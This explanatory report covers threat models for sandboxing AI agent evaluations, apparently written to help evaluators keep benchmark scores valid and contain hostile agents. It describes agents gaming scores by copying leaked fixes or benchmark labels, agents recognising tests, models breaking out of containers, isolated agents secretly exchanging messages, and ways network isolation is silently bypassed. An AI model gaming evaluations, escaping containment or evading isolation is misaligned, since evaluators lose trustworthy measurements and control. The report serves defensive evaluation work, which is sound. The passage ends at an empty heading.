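# Threat models for sandboxing AI agent evaluations: validity fences for cooperative agents and containment of adversarial ones

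## What does an evaluation sandbox protect, and from whom?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps using tools, such as a command line (or shell), a web browser or a programming interface to another service. AI companies, government institutes and independent testers evaluate what agents can do by setting them tasks and scoring the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a common scoring rule. Because an agent issues commands to a real computer, evaluators run those commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and networks the commands can reach.

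Sandboxes are used both to keep a cooperative agent's score valid and to contain an adversarial agent. An agent that attempts its task as intended can still delete a file that the scoring depends on, or find the published solution on the web, and its score then no longer measures its ability. Keeping such an agent on its task is mainly a measurement problem. Another agent might try to escape the sandbox or falsify its score, and containing it is a computer security problem. The same software often does both jobs, so the statement that an agent "ran in a sandbox" is uninformative unless the evaluator also states what the sandbox was protecting and from what kind of agent.

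### One coding task, from start to score

Suppose a benchmark includes a small software project with a date function that goes wrong in leap years. The agent has to fix the bug, and tests that the agent does not see check whether the fix works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes Inspect, an open-source framework for running such evaluations. *Sandboxing*, a page of Inspect's documentation, explains where each part of an evaluation runs.

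The evaluator first starts the harness on a host machine. This software runs the agent on each task, passes on the agent's tool requests and keeps the record. It reads the task's benchmark entry, which contains the agent's instruction, the project files and the answer key (here, the hidden tests). It then creates a fresh sandbox, copies the project into it and runs the task's setup script, if there is one. Inspect gives every task its own sandbox, even when hundreds of tasks share one configuration, so that work on one task does not disturb another.

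Next the harness sends the instruction to the model, which usually runs somewhere else, often on its developer's servers. The model returns text that includes a request, for example to list the files in a directory. The harness handles the request in its own process, executes the shell command inside the sandbox and returns the output to the model, which replies with another request. This loop may repeat dozens of times. When the agent reports that the repair is finished, or runs out of time, a scorer determines whether the attempt passed. The scorer is a program or, in some benchmarks, a second model. In this case it runs the hidden tests on the repaired project. The harness then saves the log and deletes the sandbox. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from instruction to score.

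The model and the harness stay outside the sandbox, and the harness sends the model's commands in to be executed. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents this separation as a distinguishing feature of the design. But Inspect also lets scorers execute commands in the sandbox, so a scorer may have to run its checks on a machine that the agent has already altered.

The sandbox boundary also covers less than it appears to. AISI points out that cutting off a sandbox's network access affects only the processes inside it. A custom tool whose code runs in the harness can still reach the internet, and so can a web-search tool that bypasses the sandbox. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, describes a related case in *Isolation Levels*, which documents its evaluation platform. Some model providers run tools such as web search on their own servers, where the sandbox's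 network rules have no effect. An evaluator could therefore truthfully report that the sandbox had no internet access even though the agent did.

Most sandboxes combine a few standard components. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and network but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. The kernel matters because, as METR explains, code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it, and several sandboxes may share one machine. An allowlist restricts a sandbox to listed network destinations. For example, it could let the agent in the leap-year task download Python packages from their public index and reach nothing else.

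### The score, the evaluator's systems and third parties

Most evaluators think first of protecting the validity of the score. A score is valid to the extent that it reflects the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and any other influence on it is contamination. In the leap-year task, a file left over from someone else's attempt would contaminate the score, and so would a copy of the repaired project on a public website. Microsoft describes ThinkingBox, an environment for testing agents on business tasks, whose scorer inspects the state in which the agent leaves the system, because an agent may report that it added a customer's special request to a booking when the field is still empty. According to Microsoft, scoring by final state works only if the benchmark controls the starting state and every way the state can change. Isolating the environment provides much of that control.

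A sandbox does not fully ensure that an evaluation is valid, and it can introduce a new problem. In one experiment, AISI found that an agent could infer that it was in a sandboxed evaluation from the nature of its deployment and what it knew of AISI's work. An agent that infers this may not behave as it would in ordinary use. Strengthening the sandbox does not solve this problem, and conspicuous restrictions may make it worse.

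The evaluator's own systems also need protection: the host machine, other runs on the same machine, the answer keys, the logs, and the harness's passwords and access keys. So does any third party whose computers or data the agent can reach. Some benchmarks avoid the risk to third parties by having no network access, but many of AISI's evaluations require the agent to use outside services that the institute does not control, such as documentation sites and code repositories. The agent could include sensitive information in its requests to them.

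A single run can protect one of these interests and not the other. Disconnecting the network does a great deal to protect third parties, but it doesn't stop the agent from editing files that the scorer reads. Conversely, an agent could repair the leap-year bug honestly, earn a valid pass and still send a confidential file to an outside service. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) makes almost the same distinction. It separates a containment breach, in which harm travels outward, from corruption of the evidence, which produces what the paper calls false assurance, where the altered record supports a stronger claim than the true record would. False assurance seems easier to overlook, because it does no immediate damage to anyone outside the evaluation and so nobody complains.

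### A threat model in five items

To say that a sandbox is "secure" is to leave most of the sentence out. A threat model completes it by stating five things:

1. what the evaluator wants to protect;
2. what kind of agent the evaluator assumes;
3. which paths that agent can use;
4. which components the evaluator trusts;
5. what the arrangement guarantees if the assumptions hold.

Singh and colleagues use a slightly different list for individual threats: the actor (with a goal, knowledge and capability), the path, the boundary violated, the target, the impact, the control and the remaining risk. Their list suits the analysis of a particular attack, but when designing a benchmark it helps to list trust separately. The trusted base is the set of components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. These components are easy to leave unstated because people pay little attention to something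 they all rely on until it fails.

The second item determines most of the others. A cooperative agent attempts the task as intended and respects the limits it knows of, but can cross a boundary by mistake. A gaming agent tries to get a passing score and will use unintended routes to do so, but doesn't aim to cause wider harm. A hostile agent uses every path it can reach to escape, cause harm or hide what it does. For the leap-year task, these assumptions lead to very different threat models.

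| | Cooperative agent | Gaming agent | Hostile agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To protect | The score; files outside the project | The score, and with it the hidden tests and the scorer | The score, the host, the evaluator's access keys, outside services |
| Paths | Whatever an ordinary attempt at the repair might touch, including by mistake | Also anything that reveals the tests or alters the recorded result | Everything within reach, including flaws in the kernel and the harness |
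| Trusted | The sandbox's settings, and the agent's respect for stated limits | The scorer, the harness, the store of hidden tests | As few components as possible, each of them hardened against attack |
| Guarantee | Ordinary mistakes neither change the score nor leave the workspace | A pass means that the agent repaired the function | Harm stays inside even when the agent attacks the boundary |

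Treating an agent as cooperative or adversarial is a design assumption. It does not require knowing the model's motives, which an evaluator may have no reliable way of establishing. For example, AISI has published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers, and reports that advanced models can reliably do so, when prompted, if the container has certain common configuration errors. A model that breaks out because the task told it to is following instructions, but the evaluator still has to build the surrounding isolation as if for a hostile agent, because the commands arriving at the boundary are the same in both cases.

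A cooperative agent can still cause harm. In a joint evaluation by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) examined data leakage in 12 realistic tasks, from areas such as customer support and software operations, in which no one attacked or tricked the agent. Earlier research had concentrated on deliberate data theft through manipulated inputs, but they were concerned that an agent can expose sensitive information while carrying out a benign request. Third parties therefore belong in the threat model of any benchmark with real data or real network access, even if the evaluator fully trusts the agent.

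### Accident and attack

The difference between a cooperative and a hostile agent corresponds to an old distinction in computer security. Butler Lampson's *Redundancy and Robustness in Memory Protection* divides threats to a computer system by cause, into accident and malice. Protection against accidents should limit the damage and detect it quickly. Malice is harder to defend against because an attacker deliberately seeks out weak points that an accident would hit only by chance, and because the outcomes people fear most from it, exposure of data and unobtrusive modification, are the hardest to detect afterwards.

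Lampson therefore distinguished "defensive" protection, which makes bad events unlikely, from "absolute" protection, which is supposed to make them impossible whatever program is running inside. He was wary of the confidence that absolute protection inspires, because its guarantee holds only if every hardware and software component the program can interact with works correctly and the boundary is set up without mistakes. He still considered it necessary against a malicious, competent and determined intruder, but thought defensive protection more appropriate in many other cases. He mentioned several systems he had helped design that protected their debugging tools from a faulty program but left that program free to delete all its user's files.

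Many commercial systems of the 1970s had features for preventing mistakes, and these could be good enough that any breach was probably deliberate. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) held that it was still wrong to claim that such systems provided any security. They also observed that design errors that open unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use, because normal users do not try improper paths. Similarly, ten thousand uneventful runs by cooperative agents are good evidence that a sandbox suits cooperative agents, but weak evidence about how it would fare under attack.

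A "validity fence" is isolation meant to keep a cooperative agent's result uncontaminated. The term is not established, and the closest idea in the older literature is the mistake-prevention features of the 1970s. Adversarial containment is isolation meant to hold even when the agent actively attacks it.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is an early statement of the containment problem. A customer wants to use a program, the service, that somebody else has written, and has to give it confidential data. Lampson called making sure that the service does not pass the data to the service's owner the confinement problem, and listed ways in which the data could get out. Some are obvious, such as a file that the owner can read later. Others use legitimate outputs, such as the bill that the owner receives for the service. The most awkward are covert channels, which nobody intended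 for communication, such as the program's effect on the speed of a shared machine.

The simplest remedy is total isolation, where the confined program may not call any other program. Lampson judged this impractical because even routine requests to the supervisor (roughly, today's kernel) can leak information. He proposed instead that any program a confined program calls must be either confined or trusted. The supervisor cannot be confined, so it has to block every channel, and he doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Where closing a covert channel is impractical, the customer can accept a limit on how much information passes through it. He also noted that confinement is a constraint on a program while it runs, not a property of the program. This applies equally to agents, since the same model can be confined in one harness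 and unconfined in another.

If we treat the evaluator as the customer and the agent as the service, most of this carries over, including the trusted base. Lampson set aside the possibility that the service fails to perform as advertised, partly because incorrect outputs would at least leave the customer with evidence. That reasoning does not carry over to an agent that games the evaluation, because its passing score looks the same as the score of an agent that did the work. An evaluator therefore has to protect the integrity of the result as well as the confidentiality of the data.

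On August 7, 2025, AISI released its sandboxing tools with guidance that sorts isolation by tools, host and network, and ranked these threats for its own work. Accidental damage to infrastructure was "the primary current concern". AISI was also increasingly running evaluations that deliberately test whether an agent can escape, as part of its research on cyber risks and autonomy. It was still researching defences against misaligned models that might actively attack their sandboxes, and it listed attacks from inside the sandbox on the harness's own code as a possible future risk. The ranking is relevant beyond AISI, which had already helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the tools.

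The documentation has since moved towards assuming that the model is hostile. AISI now tells evaluators not to rely on restricted user rights inside a container to hold an adversarial model, because a capable model may gain full rights there. Inspect also blocks containers from writing to the host's files by default, because a malicious agent could use that access to weaken the isolation of later runs.

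## How can an agent with no bad intent spoil a benchmark result?

Programmers often start on a bug by reading the project's history to see when it appeared, and an agent working on the leap-year task may do the same. If the evaluator copied the project with its complete history, the agent will find the later change in which the maintainers fixed the date function. The agent has followed its instructions and attacked nothing, but its pass doesn't show that it could have worked out the fix itself.

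An agent with no bad intent can spoil a benchmark result by solving a task with information that the evaluator did not intend it to have and that it would lack in the real setting the task imitates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this solution contamination. CAISI's *Background*, part of a November 2025 write-up on cheating in agent evaluations, sets aside whether the model understood that a solution was off limits, because only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, also assume nothing about motive. They call contamination "acquired" when the model obtains the answer during the run, and they separate it from four kinds that reach the model through training. Acquired contamination depends on the model, the harness and the time of the run, so a benchmark's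 publisher cannot rule it out for people who later run the benchmark. Keeping the test set private doesn't rule it out either, because the answers may be in the environment or may reach the web later.

A sandbox can only affect answers that an agent acquires during an evaluation. The Decoder reported on a test in which researchers gave eleven models questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, without any search or browsing tools. One model, MiniMax M2.5, still answered 44.5% of them, apparently from memory, which no network rule could have prevented.

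### What the workspace gives away

SWE-bench is the best-documented case. Its tasks are real bug reports from open-source projects, and the agent receives each project roughly as it stood before the repair. For SWE-bench Verified, a more carefully checked subset, 93 software developers vetted the tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that three of them reviewed each task for a clear description and appropriate tests. Their review missed a fault in the environment. In 2025, users discovered that the repositories still contained commits (saved changes) from after the bug report, and that agents were finding information in them. The maintainers had written code to remove these commits and believed it worked. They have since patched it.

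CAISI searched its own logs with a transcript-analysis tool and checked the hits by hand. It found some runs in which Anthropic's Opus 4 had looked at later commits, but none in which the model had seen the solution to its task. In one of these runs, the model searched the history for a string connected with the tests and found a later change to the test logic, which was useful information but not the solution. Access to future commits probably had a larger effect elsewhere. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which restricting that access lowered measured performance.

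The patch repaired one benchmark, but others have the same weakness. In 2026 Cursor, which sells a coding tool, examined how Opus 4.8 Max had solved coding-benchmark tasks and found that in 9% of runs the model had taken the fix from the history bundled with the project. Cursor also describes a subtler leak, involving a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program. The agent sensibly began by trying to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the sandbox. But the sandbox image dated from after the repair, so the installed copy contained a clue that the bug had already been fixed.

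Solutions can also lie in files that nobody thinks of as part of the task. CAISI found that agents had discovered the answer to a task in Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles in which the agent must recover a secret string. Someone had accidentally left the string in a task configuration file that was accessible from the environment. Temporary files and build products left over from preparing the task may contain solutions too. Compagna (2026) reported in *Recall, not reasoning* that a security benchmark run by his company, Endor Labs, had first shown strong results for several new agents. A closer review found that the results were inflated, partly by "workspace leakage" and partly by the models' recall of published patches, which deleting files would not prevent.

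Earlier runs can leave the same sort of material behind. Suppose the evaluator runs the leap-year task ten times and, to save time, resets only the source files between attempts. The first agent commits its repair to the project's history, or leaves a note explaining what was wrong. The other nine then start with a worked solution. This raises the average score and makes the error bars unreliable, because the usual calculation assumes the ten runs are independent, but nine of them have copied from the first.

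### Settings, caches and accounts

Many coding agents load personal settings, standing instructions and memory files when they start. An evaluator who runs the agent from their own user account may therefore give it a memory file containing their notes from building the task. A standing instruction to ask before editing any file can also stall an unattended run, so the agent fails a task it could have solved. In both cases, the score depends on the evaluator's configuration as well as the agent, and another team running the same model on the same tasks may get a different score.

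Inherited credentials (passwords, access keys and open login sessions) give the agent access to more systems and data. If the evaluator is logged in to a code-hosting service, the agent may be able to open the private repository that holds the hidden tests or publish changes under the evaluator's name. The agent does not need to search for the credentials, because ordinary command-line programs use a stored login automatically.

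Simultaneous runs can interfere with each other even when each has its own sandbox, because they may share resources outside the sandboxes, commonly a download cache or an account with an outside service. One run may build a corrected version of a package and store it in the cache, and a second run may then install it. If two agents share a calendar account, one may cancel a meeting that the other has to reschedule, and a scorer that inspects the final state will fail the second agent for something it did not do. Runs that share an access key can also use up its request limit, so that the runs at the end of the queue fail because they can no longer use the service.

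Evaluators should not assume that parallel runs are independent. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Those agents communicated deliberately, so the case falls outside the cooperative threat model, but a forgotten shared folder would break the same assumption for cooperative agents.

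### Answers met during web search

Agents that search the web can find the benchmark they are being tested on. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, named and measured this problem. The paper defines it as a search returning clues to an answer because the page derives from the evaluation set.

Researchers ran three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions), SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and GPQA (difficult science questions), and logged every source the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if one of the sources was a copy of that benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened for about 3.4% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% on SimpleQA and 2% to 4% on GPQA, depending on the agent. In one log,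 the agent compared its own wrong answer with the label in a stranger's copy of the dataset and chose the label.

Agents scored higher on the contaminated questions of Humanity's Last Exam than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore reran the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. On GPQA, comparing contaminated and uncontaminated questions had shown no benefit from the leak, but the rerun revealed one for Perplexity's Deep Research agent. CAISI's *Background* later summarised the study as showing that blocking Hugging Face cut performance by about 15%, which makes the effect sound far larger than it was because the drop applies only to the contaminated questions.

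The count of contaminated questions is almost certainly too low, because the detector recognised only Hugging Face addresses containing the benchmark's name and would have missed a copy on a personal blog. Han and colleagues also restricted searches to pages dated before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that later pages had been helping, although the date filter relied on page metadata that is sometimes missing. The team asked for some third-party copies of Humanity's Last Exam to be removed or restricted, but this can only partly fix the problem. The official versions of that benchmark and of GPQA already restricted access and contained canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that let developers filter the data out of training sets. People had re-uploaded the questions anyway, sometimes after removing the canary string.

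A later study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used a finer measure that distinguished links to benchmark material, pages that contain the question without its answer, and pages that contain both. Another language model judged whether a page revealed the answer. When checked against human labels on one dataset, it found 83.3% of the true cases and raised no false alarms. The researchers then ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent on six sets of medical questions. The agent retrieved the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions on MedMCQA, an older set drawn from medical entrance exams, and for about 1% on MedXpertQA.

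Wang and colleagues put the resulting inflation at up to 4%. They also state that accuracy exceeds 95% once the agent has retrieved the answer, however hard the task, but their own results show 97.5% on MedMCQA and only 72.7% on MedXpertQA, the latter based on just 22 questions. The inflation estimate also calls for some caution, because it compares different groups of questions as if they were equally difficult. On MedQA, the agent did worse on questions that led it to benchmark-related links (88.0% correct) than on the others (92.8%), probably because it searches longer when a question is hard and so has more chances to come across the benchmark.

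Coding agents ran into the same problem on SWE-bench Verified, where CAISI had allowed internet access so that they could install the software packages their tasks required. The newest version of a package contains the fix that the task asks for, and in two runs across 498 tasks OpenAI's o3 read the newer code and used it. On Cybench, CAISI found that three solutions by GPT-5 and one by o3 came from write-ups posted after the original competitions. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman's summary of CAISI's findings, gives the affected share of logs as at least 0.3% for Cybench and at least 0.1% for SWE-bench Verified.

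Those logs come from models released in 2025 or earlier. In Cursor's 2026 analysis, Opus 4.8 Max found the merged fix or the corrected source file on the public web in 57% of trajectories and reproduced it almost word for word. The figures come from different harnesses and detection methods, so they can't establish a trend, and Cursor sells coding agents, which gives it an interest in how rival models look. Still, the difference is very large and consistent with other evidence. Superconductor, another vendor, identified 12 runs in which agents had searched GitHub for the original change, and it has since added a clean-up step and blocked direct web access. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI company Poolside, reports that after the company cleaned up the history in its local copies, agents went to the public repository instead. Looking up how a project's maintainers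 dealt with a bug is normal engineering practice, so an agent that does this may be entirely cooperative unless the instruction forbids it.

BrowseComp is harder to protect, because it measures the ability to search the web. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that had worked through about 30 million tokens (word fragments) on BrowseComp began to recognise that they were being tested, and searched for the benchmark's specification. This is close to the line between cooperating and gaming, because the agent has chosen a different route to the score, though perhaps one that nobody had told it to avoid. The result is contaminated whether an agent looks for the test deliberately or finds an answer page by accident.

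### How far contamination moves a score

A simple formula gives the size of the error. Let *c* be the share of tasks that are contaminated, *s* the agent's true pass rate and *a* its pass rate on the contaminated tasks. Then

measured score = (1 − *c*)*s* + *ca*

Suppose an agent can really solve 40% of the tasks, 10% of the tasks are contaminated, and it passes 95% of those. The measured score is 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.455. The bias is the measured score minus *s*, which simplifies to *c*(*a* − *s*). Here it is 0.10 × 0.55, or 5.5 percentage points. Contamination therefore inflates the score most when it is common and the agent would otherwise have failed the contaminated tasks. If an agent looks up the fix for a bug that it would have repaired anyway, the lookup is improper but adds nothing to the score, so Cursor's 57% is not itself a measure of inflation.

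The study by Han and colleagues gives real values for Humanity's Last Exam. With *c* at about 0.034 and a difference of roughly 15 points between *a* and *s*, the bias is about half a point. That is too small to change anyone's view of an agent's general ability, but it could reverse the order of two nearly tied agents at the top of a ranking.

The formula uses the same *s* for contaminated and clean tasks. Contaminated tasks may be easier or harder than average, so the agent's score on them should be compared with what it would have scored on the same tasks without the leak. Han and colleagues estimated that score directly with their rerun, while Wang and colleagues had to assume it.

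Leaked answers distort comparisons between agents in two ways. Suppose two agents both have a true pass rate of 40%, but only one searches persistently enough to find the leaked answers. With *c* = 0.10 and *a* = 0.95, that agent scores 45.5% and the other scores 40%, and a reader will attribute the gap to ability. If both agents instead find every leaked answer, the contamination hides part of any real difference between them. With the same values, true rates of 40% and 60% become 45.5% and 63.5%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18.

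Leftover state can also lower a score. An earlier run of the leap-year task might leave the project half edited, with the disk nearly full or a background process holding a file open, so that a correct repair fails its tests. If this affects 10% of tasks, and the agent passes 10% of those instead of its usual 40%, the measured score is 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.37, three points too low. The agent may also distort its own score. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that an agent looking for security flaws can accidentally patch one and then fail to find it. An agent can also write a faulty test program, mistake the crash for a flaw in the target and get credit from a scorer that checks only for a crash.

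A plausible total score is poor evidence that the environment was clean, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, an agent might have a true pass rate of 40%. If 5% of the tasks leak their answers and the agent passes 95% of those, while another 10% start in a damaged state and it passes 10% of those, its measured score is 39.75%, even though 15% of the tasks measured something else.

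### Emails, purchases and other effects on people

The paths differ in whether they contaminate the score, harm other people or do both.

| Path | Possible effect on the score | Possible harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Files or history from earlier runs | Reveals a solution, or breaks the starting state | Exposes private data that an earlier run left behind |
| Reference solution in the workspace | Replaces problem-solving with copying | Usually none |
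| Answers on the web | Replaces problem-solving with lookup | Search queries can disclose confidential task details |
| Inherited settings, memory or credentials | Adds hints or unwanted restrictions | Gives access to private accounts, or lets the agent act in someone's name |
| Shared caches and accounts | Makes runs depend on one another | Alters data that colleagues or customers use |
| Real emails, purchases or database changes | None, unless the change reaches the scorer or a later run | Misleads recipients, spends money, destroys records |

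The last row differs from the others because the task may require the side effect. An agent told to book a flight has to pay for it, and if the booking site is real, the charge is too. The run can still be a valid measurement of the agent's ability to book flights. A database change is more likely to both cause real harm and spoil the benchmark result. If an agent processing a refund deletes a live customer record, the customer suffers, and the next run of the same task starts from a database without that customer.

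*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues), a joint test by the Singapore and Korea institutes, measures how often helpful agents mishandle data. It sorts the failures into five types: failing to recognise sensitive data, sending information to the wrong audience, breaking a stated data-handling policy, retrieving or passing on more than the task required, and going into systems or records outside the task. Each institute built its own version of the test environment, with a second language model playing the user. For every task they wrote between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for correctness and some for safety, and a model judged the full record of each run against them. A typical criterion was that no email disclosed an access key.

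None of the three agents tested was fully correct and fully safe across all the scenarios. Agents often finished the task but mishandled data along the way, for example by reading information they didn't need or sending it to inappropriate recipients. With 12 tasks and three agents, the study is too small to show how often this would happen in general use, and the reviewers also found gaps in how the judging model had interpreted some runs. Even so, scoring only task completion would have counted many of the runs as successes.

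A naive safety score can also err in the opposite direction, by rewarding an agent that fails before it writes the email and so has no chance to leak anything in it. Baek and colleagues marked the safety criteria in such cases as not applicable, left them out of the safety percentage and tracked how often this happened.

The institutes' set-up also illustrates the risk to third parties. Most of the tools ran on local imitation servers filled with invented data, which kept the agents off the internet and reduced the chance of irreversible actions. The chat service Slack was too difficult to reproduce, so the institutes connected the agents to an actual workspace, where an agent's messages counted as visible to real users. A leak of confidential information there would be an actual disclosure as well as a test result.

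## How is a validity fence for a cooperative agent built?

A developer's laptop is convenient for running a small benchmark, but it is full of things that can spoil the results. Suppose a developer has 50 code-repair tasks, including the leap-year bug, and wants ten runs of each. Her laptop holds personal instructions for coding agents, an open login to a code-hosting site, a folder of reference solutions and a working internet connection. She assumes the agent is cooperative, so her fence has to keep these things from affecting honest work, but it does not have to withstand an agent determined to reach them.

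If she uses Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework, she first chooses where the agent's commands will run. The "local" option provides no sandbox, so commands run on the laptop's file system with her user rights. UK AISI's *Sandboxes*, the documentation for people who extend Inspect, reserves this option for evaluations that already run inside another sandbox. The "docker" option uses Docker, a program for running containers, to start a separate container for each sample, Inspect's term for one benchmark entry.

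### A clean start for every run

Between attempts, resetting a project with the reset command in Git, the program that tracks its history, can leave behind files that an earlier agent added. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) avoided this problem in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, which compares three sets of tools for coding agents. They kept each project and its Python installation in read-only layers, let the agent write to a temporary layer on top, and deleted the temporary layer before testing the next set of tools. This restores the exact starting state without downloading or installing anything again. When a run exceeded its time limit, they also killed every process the agent had started, since a leftover background process can interfere with later runs.

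In Inspect, developers get much the same result by letting the framework remove each container after its run. An interrupted clean-up can leave containers behind, which developers can delete with a separate command from AISI. Starting containers in advance saves time and is harmless as long as nobody reuses them. *EvoRiskBench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents that work in a user's workspace, keeps a pool of unused containers and destroys each one after a single case, even if the run failed. According to its documentation, this does not make simultaneous runs independent. Running too many containers at once on a laptop can use up its memory and make runs fail, so Inspect by default limits their number to twice the number of processors.

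A benchmark should give the agent a clean environment at the start of each attempt, however it defines an attempt. *SWE-Chain* (2026) tests agents on a series of software upgrades, each building on the last, so it keeps one container for the whole series. After each upgrade, it moves the finished work to a protected directory so that it won't distract the agent.

The agent's home directory, with its settings and memory files, needs the same treatment as the project. Yang and colleagues created a temporary configuration directory for every run, containing only the login details and minimal settings the agent needed. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which measures unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, did this across 9,600 runs. Environment variables, the named values that a program inherits from whoever starts it, often include access keys. Starting with no variables and adding the few the task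 needs is safer than starting with the developer's own and trying to remember which to delete.

Inspect's harness calls the model from outside the sandbox, so the container doesn't need a key to the model provider's service. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, METR's platform enforces the same separation by rejecting any evaluation whose configuration contains such a key. A commercial coding agent that runs entirely inside the container does need access to its provider. The developer can create a key for the benchmark alone, with a spending limit.

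### Removing the answers

SWE-bench's maintainers mistakenly believed they had copied each project without its later history. Yang and colleagues used a more drastic method, reducing each repository to a single commit and then deleting every reference to the old commits and the stored data behind them. Because they also fixed the new commit's author and date, the same files always produce the same identifier, so anyone repeating the experiment can check that they are starting from the same files.

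The single commit makes the task somewhat less realistic, because a programmer investigating a bug would normally read the project's earlier history, and the agent can't. Keeping the history up to the bug report would be more realistic, but the developer would then have to be sure that nothing later remains. For a small benchmark on a laptop, the single commit is the safer choice.

Answers also remain in less obvious forms, such as compiled tests and Git data. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a comparison of the software that runs coding agents, removed the hidden tests from its tasks in the FeatureBench benchmark, along with the compiled copies that Python creates automatically, which can reveal what the tests check. It left the upstream Git data in place for its tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, although both sides of each comparison received identical copies.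 An equal leak keeps a comparison fair, but it can inflate both scores and narrow the gap between them.

Evaluators should add hidden tests to the project only after the agent has stopped. Even then, a cooperative agent's work can interfere with them, for example if it wrote its own test file under the same name. Before adding the tests, Yang and colleagues restored the existing files that the tests would change and removed any of the agent's files that conflicted with files the tests would add. They also counted a run as failed if the test program found no tests to run, since some test programs report success in that case.

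The remaining source of variation is the image, the saved file system from which Docker creates a container. By default, Inspect uses a standard Python image identified by a tag, a readable label such as "3.12-bookworm". The publisher can move a tag to a newer image at any time, so two runs a month apart may use different software. AISI therefore suggests identifying the image by its digest, a checksum that matches only one image, though the developer then has to update the digest manually to receive security fixes. Pinning the image makes the environment repeatable, but it also preserves any faults in the image. If the image already contains the repaired version of a program, as in the jq case, every run will contain the same clue.

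### How a memory setting can switch the internet back on

When the developer supplies no configuration, or only a Dockerfile (the recipe for building an image), Inspect generates the remaining Docker settings and turns off the container's network. This setting applies only while the container is running, so Docker can still download the project's packages when it builds the image. With those packages installed, an ordinary repair shouldn't need the internet.

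Suppose one of the 50 projects runs out of memory, and the developer writes a short configuration file that only raises the memory limit to two gigabytes. According to AISI, a custom configuration completely replaces the generated one, including the line that disabled the network. Docker's default then applies and allows outbound access, so the agent can read the maintainers' fix on the public web. The developer has to add `network_mode: none` to her file to disable the network again.

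Web search and custom tools that run outside the sandbox bypass this setting, so she also has to leave them out of the agent's tool list. If a task uses several containers, such as a web application and its database, an internal network lets them communicate without reaching the internet.

Some tasks need a network connection. *ParanoiaEval* permits only the model provider's service, while *SWE-Chain* blocks certain code-hosting and package sites and leaves the rest of the web open. An allowlist is easier to defend, because whoever writes a blocklist has to anticipate every site that might carry an answer, and people republish benchmark answers in unexpected places. Even an allowlist doesn't control what the agent sends to a permitted site, such as an upload to a package index, an example METR gives.

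Moving a task between machines can also change its fence. METR's usual platform, a cluster of servers, denies network access unless someone grants it and prevents one run from reaching another. These guarantees do not carry over to a laptop running the same task with Docker, where Docker's own network rules apply. The developer should therefore test the fence on the machine that will run the benchmark. *Same Model, Different Harness* checked before every run that the project was at the right commit and that the container had no administrator rights, no access to Docker's controls and no route to the internet. The test was fail-closed, meaning the model did not start if any check failed. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), which tests agents on physics simulations, likewise verifies before launching a task that the agent can't read the reference solutions.

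### Stand-ins for real services

Switching off the network would make some tasks impossible, such as sending a message or deploying a program. The usual solution is a stand-in that accepts the agent's request without carrying it out. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) uses stand-ins in a safety benchmark that tests how agents handle "skills", packages of instructions and code that users download to extend an agent. The benchmark pairs each of 263 risky skills selected from public marketplaces with a harmless user request.

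The researchers replaced every external interaction, including database operations and deployment commands, with a local stub or an imitation service. A stub is a small program that replaces the real command, returns a fixed reply and records the request. If the agent tries to deploy a program, the stub records what it tried to deploy and where, and nothing leaves the laptop. The home directory contained invented credentials and preferences, so an agent could find an access key and misuse it without exposing anyone's account. The researchers then ran each task with a standard agent to check that the records were enough to judge what the agent had attempted.

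The safest tested configuration still took unsafe actions in about 17% of the 263 tasks, or roughly 45. None of the users' requests was harmful, so this is good evidence that stubs are worth building even for an agent with good intentions. But a stub records only the requests that reach it. Code in a malicious skill might contact a server directly, so the network also needs to be disabled. A skill written to attack the sandbox would fall outside the cooperative threat model.

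Fixed replies can also make a task too easy. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark that scores agents by the final state of their tools, tested two models on a version of its tasks in which text merely described the expected changes. Both models scored higher than when they had to make the changes. The text version hid failures, such as invalid entries and missing files, that had lowered their scores in the real environment. A stand-in calendar should therefore store the meetings the agent creates and reject impossible dates, as a real one would.

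### Written instructions and limits that a process could ignore

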